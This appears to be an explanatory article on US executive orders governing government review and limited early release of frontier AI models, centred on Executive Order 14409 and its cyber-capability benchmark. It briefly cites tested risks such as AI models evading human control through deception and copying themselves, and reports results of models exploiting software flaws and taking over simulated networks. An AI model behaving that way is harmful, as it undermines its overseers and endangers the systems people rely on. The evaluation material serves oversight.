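# Government briefings and limited releases of frontier AI models under US executive orders

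## How Washington came to review AI models before release

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the United States government asks companies that build advanced artificial intelligence to show it their most capable models before release and to give selected organisations early access. The process is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to license models. Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used its separate export control powers to force two models from the AI company Anthropic offline.

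### Frontier models and software flaws

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as better ones appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the American companies that build frontier models. A general-purpose model does many kinds of work. The same model can draft a letter and write a computer program, and a model that writes programs well can usually check other people's programs for mistakes.

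This last skill worried officials. Large programs contain errors, and some let an outsider read private data or take over a machine. A defender who finds such an error can write a correction, called a patch, and send it to everyone who uses the program, while an attacker can write an exploit, code that uses the error to break in. Because both must first find the error, a model that speeds up the search helps whichever of them uses it. Users' safety then depends largely on whether they install the patch before someone attacks them.

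In the spring of 2026, only a few companies could use the models that were best at this, and they had agreed to restrictions. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) predicted that access would widen as other developers caught up, not all of them under the same restrictions. Giving defenders a head start is an attempt to use the time before that happens. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likened such models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have civilian and military uses and which many governments already control by international agreement.

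### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can tell an agency to design a test, open an office, spend money that Congress has granted or make fuller use of a power it already holds. It cannot impose a duty on a private company unless a statute authorises it. As the legal journal Just Security pointed out, Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute that would support a licensing scheme, and courts would quickly block an attempt to run such a scheme without one. The president therefore conceded little by promising in the order not to create any "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that ignores an export control, however, breaks the law, because Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to restrict exports of technology.

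Several agencies share the work:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department (the administration's "Department of War"), intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems; its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", the order's term for those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.
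- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
- The Treasury, under Secretary Scott Bessent, has the job of forming a clearinghouse through which government and industry find software flaws and distribute patches.
- The Commerce Department houses both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with their developers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.
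- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

### From repeal to alarm

Trump's order had a precedent in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and for more than a year afterwards his administration treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. The AI Action Plan it published in July 2025 reflected this view. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a national policy that would create no new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The administration did not make cybersecurity a priority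 either. Trump significantly cut CISA's funding and staff, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the draft order.

Testing still continued under agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all arranged for CAISI to examine their models for national security risks before release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the government had no settled way to act on a worrying result.

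In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, by the company's account, could find and exploit zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Zero-day flaws are ones that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. OpenAI soon followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with similar skills, which made it harder to treat such models as one company's problem.

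Officials improvised at first. The White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn described the result as an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's expansion of access to its own model did not face the same scrutiny.

In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a far more formal system, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines before sale. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media. Meanwhile the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed to lead the testing. Commerce already had CAISI, but Kahn noted that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or to the security agencies' advanced hacking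 expertise.

### The signing that Trump called off

By the third week of May the White House had a draft order and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein called the abandoned draft about as mild a response as a serious government could make.

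Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some of the outlet's sources said instead that the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

Most accounts give the largest part to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down in March as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, but then he called the president. According to several outlets, he argued that AI companies were already cooperating, that a federal review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary procedure would work as a licence in practice and might become one in law under a later president. Earlier in May,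 he had said on his podcast that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public (Agence France-Presse, *Who killed Trump's AI order*, The Standard). He accepted that the danger from such models was real.

The point about cooperation was accurate in May 2026, but would remain so only as long as every developer with such a model chose restraint. The fear that voluntary review will become compulsory is harder to dismiss. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one, and that a government that helps choose the early users can favour some companies over others. They thought the order was worth these risks because without it, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on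 terms that changed from case to case.

Who else lobbied Trump is disputed. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had joined Sacks in persuading the White House to stop. Musk called a similar report in the Washington Post false and said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision; Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) placed all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, so close to the cancellation that the order of events is hard to establish. One of its sources gave a simpler reason for the cancellation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

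Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the order, though technology companies had pressed officials to cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 14. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury, rather than CISA or the Commerce Department's standards institute, should lead the search for software flaws. The source also asked whether a company that gave Washington a model for 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

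Others pushed in the opposite direction. According to a White House official cited by TechCentral.ie, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought Sacks's approach did not go far enough, and Cairncross was caught between them. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters wrote to the president to ask for testing and government approval of powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

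### Thirty days instead of ninety

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump discussed it with his staff and Sacks on Monday, June 1, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

Gizmodo printed the leaked May draft in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost identical. Under the draft, developers would be invited to give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days; the signed order reduces this to up to 30. Both periods are counted back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", not to the public, a detail that much of the press coverage missed. The signed order also requires the lead agencies to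 consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, the department's standards institute; the draft named only the head of NIST.

Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had won the shorter window and a voluntary framework where others wanted a mandatory one. It also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing. They may have done so in an earlier round. But the draft that Trump refused to sign on May 21 was already voluntary and contained the same clause, word for word. The shorter window addressed the complaint about delay, but anyone who feared in May that the process would turn into licensing had the same reason to fear it in June.

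The cut from 90 days to 30 substantially eased that concern. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models within three months. If each had spent the full 90 days with the government, officials could have had all six at once, and it was unclear whether CAISI had enough staff for that. At 30 days each, they would have had an average of two at a time.

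Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, but worried about how much discretion it gave the NSA director, who could use it against a company in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic.

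CSIS doubted that the order would change what developers did, since the largest already had agreements with CAISI. Arnold & Porter called it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI, and noted that the text did not specify what might happen to a company that stayed out. The order's wording is closer to CSIS's description, but events after the signing gave more support to Arnold & Porter's, as the government intervened in two companies' releases within the month.

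### Main events from April 2026

- April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations.
- May 21: Trump calls off the signing of the draft order.
- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 5: Trump issues a memorandum, NSPM-11, on the use of AI by national security agencies.
- June 12: The Commerce Department issues the export-control directive that takes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline.
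- June 26: OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will go first to a few organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).
- August 3: The White House declares the voluntary framework complete but withholds its contents, Axios reports in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
- August 4: Officials review the framework with companies; it leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on its contents.
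- September 25: Reuters reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).
- October 13: The framework remains unpublished, Conner writes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).
- Autumn: The National Cyber Director's office declines to produce key framework documents after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

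## What the executive orders of 2023 and 2026 ask of developers

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on their most powerful models, while Trump's 2026 order invites them to give officials access to the models themselves. A company could have met every requirement in the 2023 order without letting officials use its model, and it can accept every invitation in the 2026 order without reporting its own test results. Despite these differences, PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described the new framework as closely mirroring the old requirement.

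### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or showing an intent to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that lacked these abilities still counted if someone could easily modify it to gain them. Models with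 safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, also counted.

A company cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so Biden's order used computing power as a provisional test. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

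Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not they were training anything. The duty covered machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a little under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, or about 29 days at 40% of that speed. The government would have had a list of the American machines that could train a reportable model within about a month.

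A computing threshold is practical because a developer can tell from its own training plan, without hearing from an official, whether it will cross it. But the threshold is only a proxy for danger. A company with more efficient methods could stay below it and still build a model with the skills that worried Biden's officials.

Developers above the threshold had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security that protected it from tampering
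- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they guarded them against theft
- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

The order required NIST to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws and exploits, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

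Section 4.2 created a notification regime. Companies had to keep officials informed "on an ongoing basis", but the section did not tie reports to release dates or require companies to wait for an answer before releasing a model, and it gave officials no power to block a release. A separate part of the section, aimed at foreign developers, directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models.

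### The statute behind the duty

Such a duty needs a statute, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents prepare American industry to supply the national defence. Section 705 of the act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from "any person". Congress added a sentence in 2003 clarifying that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

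Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The prison term would matter more to executives than the fine, which is small for a company that can afford a frontier model. The next section of the act also lets the president ask a court to order compliance.

The statute also bars officials from publishing information a company reports if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president determines that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to report.

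Commerce had to explain why a law about defence production applied to safety tests of chatbots. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already used AI and would soon need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether enemies could steal or manipulate them. This reasoning fits questions about computing clusters and stolen weights well. It applies less directly to a test of whether a model can copy itself, although Commerce argued that the defence industry must also prepare for an enemy's use of dangerous models.

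### The 2024 rule and the repeal

Commerce first used the power on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, published the proposed rule on September 11, 2024. The rule would have made the one-time survey a regular requirement.

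Every January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, a company would have had to email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months, and about any cluster above the threshold that it was building or buying. The bureau would have replied with detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

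The proposal differed from Biden's order in some details. It raised the network speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, and left models of biological sequences to a separate survey. It also added a broad fourth subject to the bureau's questions, covering anything else about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities that "present concerns to U.S. national security". Commerce attributed this item to section 4.2 of the order, but the list in the order has only the three subjects above.

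The rule would have affected few companies. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all, or virtually all, of the models then in use fell below them. It estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

The department had not finalized the rule when Trump took office. On January 20, 2025, he signed the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked Biden's AI order (item ggg). Three days later, another White House order required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

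The repeal ended the president's instruction to collect reports, and with it the reason to finish the rule. The Defense Production Act's reporting power did not depend on Biden's order, and the act's secrecy clause still covers what companies disclosed in the 2024 survey. The plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers also lapsed. It rested on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, declared in 2015, which Trump told Congress in a March 2025 letter was still in effect. A later president who wanted either kind of report would need a new order, but not a new law as long as the act and the emergency remained in force.

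### The invitations in Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of June 2026 has a narrower subject. Most of section 2 directs agencies to improve their own cyber defences and help others do the same, partly through the clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which someone uses AI to break into computers. Only section 3 concerns the release of models, and every "shall" in it applies to officials. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until August 1, 2026 to produce a test and a framework.

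The test is a classified benchmark that measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although Biden's definition would have included it. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer is not entitled to learn how its model scored. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet that accompanied the order, described the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies would run the test themselves, though the order does not settle this.

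The framework is the part meant for developers, and the order describes it as a voluntary arrangement through which they "would be able to" do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before a planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access

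The order does not require a developer to fix a flaw that officials find, to wait for the results of their tests, or to tell the public that a review took place. It does not name an agency to receive the model; developers provide access to "the Federal Government". It also does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI already has agreements with developers. Unlike Biden's order, which listed in detail the information companies had to report, Trump's has no such list. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless expected that companies taking part might face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

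#### Terms that protect the developer

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that an employee or contractor with legitimate access will leak or steal something. The danger is serious when a government system holds a copy of a model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

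The word "use" in this list could matter most to a developer, because an agency that receives a model for testing might also want to use it in its own work. In NSPM-11, signed three days later, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A limit on use could restrict an agency to testing, but the order does not set one and leaves the content of all these terms to the framework.

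A developer whose secrets leaked would also be in a weaker position under Trump's order than under Biden's. Section 5 of Trump's order rules out any right a company could enforce in court against the government or its employees. The developer would have to rely on a contract or some other law, whereas under Biden's order the Defense Production Act made it a crime for officials to disclose what companies had reported in confidence.

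#### What the licensing disclaimer covers

Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to make a developer wait for permission, but they keep their powers under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' statutory authority. The Commerce Department's export controls against Anthropic rested on one of these other powers.

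The White House fact sheet left the words "in this section" out of its summary of the clause, so a reader could miss this limit and take the clause for a general promise. The clause also does not mention compulsory reporting. Its disclaimer would not rule out a duty like Biden's, which required companies to inform the government but not to obtain its consent, because such a duty would not be a licence.

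Critics have since concluded from the government's conduct that the distinction matters little in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". The wording of section 3 does not support that charge, so any pressure on developers has to come from elsewhere, such as the government's export powers or its contracts.

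### Thirty days before what?

The 30-day clause is the best-known part of the order, and many reports got it wrong. The government's period with a model ends when the "other trusted partners" get it, but the public may have to wait much longer. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, the first to get the model.

PPC Land incorrectly reported that companies could submit models for review "up to 30 days before public release". *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), an article in *Scientific American*, describes 30 days to assess models "before they are released", without mentioning to whom. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* refers to previews before models "are released to the public", and *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*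 (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes disclosure "prior to public release". Neither of the last two phrases is false, since the government does see the model before the public does, but a reader who combines either one with the 30-day figure will make the same mistake as PPC Land.

Other accounts read the early-access clause correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explained that the government reviews a model before other trusted partners receive it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explained that government access is followed by a narrower release to partners instead of an immediate public release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* concluded that everyone else can wait more than 30 days.

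The order doesn't limit the public's total wait for a model. The government can have the model alone for up to 30 days. The government's chosen partners and the developer's other early users then have it before the public does, but the order sets no length for this stage, which could last a day or six months. If a developer planned no partner stage, the clause would contain no date from which to count back the government's period.

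The final order cut the government's stage from the 90 days in the May draft to 30, but like the draft, it left the length of the partner stage open. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) judged the shorter window, together with the ban on licensing, more favourable to industry. The shorter window does favour companies during the government's stage, but its benefit is limited because it doesn't shorten the partner stage.

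### A dated example

Suppose an imaginary American company, Alder, is training a model that it expects to be unusually good at finding software flaws. It hopes to release the model to the public on May 12, 2027, and decides to do everything the order invites it to do. In the list below, "requested" marks a step the order invites Alder to take, "required" marks a duty or condition the order imposes, and "unspecified" marks a matter the order doesn't address.

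- January 11, 2027: Alder asks officials whether its model will count as covered. Requested. Which office it should contact, and how early in training, is unspecified.
- January 11 to February 22: Officials assess the model and the NSA director decides that it is covered. Required of the director, who alone can make the designation; the time allowed for a decision is unspecified.
- February 22: Officials inform Alder of the decision. How much they must explain is unspecified, and so is any way to appeal.
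- February 26: Alder and the government agree on terms for secrecy, security and use. Required as a condition of access, though the terms themselves are unspecified.
- March 1: Alder gives the government access to the model, 30 days before it plans to give the model to partners. Requested. Alder could offer ten days instead.
- March 15: Government testers use the model to find a serious flaw in software that many hospitals run. What Alder must do about it is unspecified; the order contains no duty to delay the release or change the model.
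- March 22: Alder and officials settle on 40 partners, among them hospitals, banks and software companies. Requested. Who decides if they disagree is unspecified.
- March 31: The partners receive the model. Requested.
- March 31 to May 12: The partners use the model to find and patch flaws in their own systems. The length of this stage is unspecified; Alder has chosen six weeks.
- May 12: Alder releases the model to the public. The order requires neither permission nor notice.

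The public gets the model 72 days after the government does, and 121 days after Alder's first contact with officials. If the clause had meant what PPC Land reported, Alder could have waited until April 12 to give the government access. By then its 40 partners would already have had the model for 12 days, so officials could not have examined it before anyone outside Alder could use it.

"Unspecified" here means only that the order itself does not specify the point. The framework that officials completed in August may settle some of these points, but according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration planned to give the details only to participating companies. Alder could therefore learn what the government expects by joining the process, but that option would not be open to a hospital that hoped to become a partner or a member of Congress who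 wanted to know how long reviews take. As a partial remedy, Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposed that officials keep the benchmark classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers could tell whether a review was likely.

Suppose that Alder began training the same model on September 1, 2026, and planned to use more than 10^26 operations. Under Biden's system, the rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have required Alder to report the run by April 15, 2026, almost nine months before its first contact with officials in the example, and then to answer questions about its security and test results. But officials would have had no right to try the model, hospitals would not have received it early through the government, and Alder could have chosen its own release date.

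### The two orders side by side

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models of mainly biological sequences; possession of a large computing cluster | The NSA director's decision that a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold |
| Duty | Report on training, the security of the weights and red-team results; report the location and power of clusters | None; developers may ask for a decision, give access and help to choose partners |
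| Recipient | Commerce Department | "The Federal Government", with no receiving agency named |
| Timing | Ongoing, and quarterly under the proposed rule; no link to release | Access for up to 30 days before planned release to other trusted partners; no set length for the partner stage |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the Defense Production Act | None in the order |
| Publicity | Public thresholds and a public draft rule; confidential company reports | Public order; classified benchmark; unpublished framework |

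## How officials decide that a model is covered

Under Executive Order 14409, officials build a classified test of hacking skill and choose the result at which a model counts as covered. The NSA director then decides whether a particular model has reached it. The order gives the two steps to different groups of officials:

| Step | Who is responsible | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director (for the White House chief of staff), the president's science adviser, and NIST (for the Commerce Secretary) |
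| Decide that a model is covered | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials |

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, advises on the test but has no named role in deciding whether a model is covered. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, expected the process to work as a classified intelligence function. In an ordinary rulemaking, by contrast, an agency publishes its draft standard and takes comments.

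The order's wording leaves some doubt about who sets the threshold. Section 3(a) requires the three lead agencies to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read literally, this gives the director the final decision on the threshold too. WSGR Data Advisor takes "such a determination" to mean only the decision about each model, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director has both powers.

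A developer can ask officials to decide whether a model is covered, but the order does not stop them from deciding without a request. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label, which depends on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". This concern is limited before release, because officials cannot run an unreleased model without its developer's permission. After release they can test it like anyone else, but by then the period for early access has passed.

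The lead agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) treats sharing them as the NSA director's choice, although the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

### What a test of hacking skill measures

Published evaluations give an idea of what the secret benchmark might contain. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported testing Claude Mythos Preview on two types of task. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must exploit a flaw in a small system to reach a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the challenges rated expert level. The other task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all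 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that can take it over might still fail against a well-guarded company.

Anyone who turns such results into a threshold has to decide how many attempts count. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, an evaluator who runs the test once will probably record a failure, but one who runs it five times has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who can easily retry is like the evaluator who runs the test five times. The same model could therefore fall on either side of a threshold, depending on how much time, money and software the evaluator gives it.

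Agencies also need to replace the tasks regularly, because once most new models solve nearly every task in a set, the set can no longer separate an ordinary model from an exceptional one. The order therefore directs agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it. In December 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model it tested.

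CAISI's public reports could have given outsiders a rough substitute for the classified results. But officials told CAISI to pause them while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Biden's order provisionally covered models based on the computing power used to train them, with a general threshold of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. The order's reporting requirement would not have covered those models unless the Commerce Department had lowered the threshold,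 which the order allowed.

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of capability halves every year. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 could then be matched in 2026 with about 1.3 × 10^25, well below a threshold of 10^26. Officials could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover more models from companies with less efficient methods, and many of those models would be harmless.

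A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based on the skill that worries officials, however the developer produced it. Just Security called the government benchmark a "sturdy foundation" for reviewing frontier models, but said the administration had undermined the benchmark by keeping review voluntary.

The drawback of relying on tests is that they can't be run until a model exists, whereas a company knows its computing budget before training begins. The order invites developers to ask about models "under development", but officials encouraged companies in August to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. A company that follows this advice may not learn that its model is covered until after it has planned the launch.

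Officials could use both measures. The rough public screen that Tech Policy Press proposed would show developers when to ask whether a model is covered, and a classified test would determine the answer.

### The framework finished in August

Officials also had until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been finished by the deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would begin to use it.

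The next day, officials went through the text with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, Axios reported, so the companies had to work largely from memory.

Companies that were not invited knew even less. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that they would stay out of the review because they did not know what they would be joining. Officials had also told companies of plans to hold a public event about the framework later in August. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished.

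#### What leaked

People briefed on the August 4 meeting outlined the framework to Axios. It defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

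In September, one of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The sources also said companies still did not know how to start the process or who would review their models. The classified benchmark may contain precise numbers, but a developer without access to them has little information for judging whether its model is covered.

This definition differs from the order's, which depends only on whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a threshold. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework may reach further there. But whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on what other models exist. Suppose two companies build models that are equally good at hacking, eight months apart. The second may no longer be state-of-the-art when it comes out, though an attacker could do just as much with it. Because the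 term is undefined, officials are free to read it loosely enough to cover the second model.

The framework's term "closed-source" excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, even though the order makes no such exception. The framework also does not restrict open models after their release. The reason is partly practical, because a voluntary process depends on developers who want the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

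That explanation does not cover American open models, whose developers could take part as easily as other developers. The administration had another reason to exclude these models, since it wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world, as Cairncross said in August, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer can shut off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall copies of an open one. Officials were already considering whether to add open models, the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported.

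#### What the lawsuit revealed

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on September 1, arguing that the public had a right to know how the government would choose which models to approve (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had received copies, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

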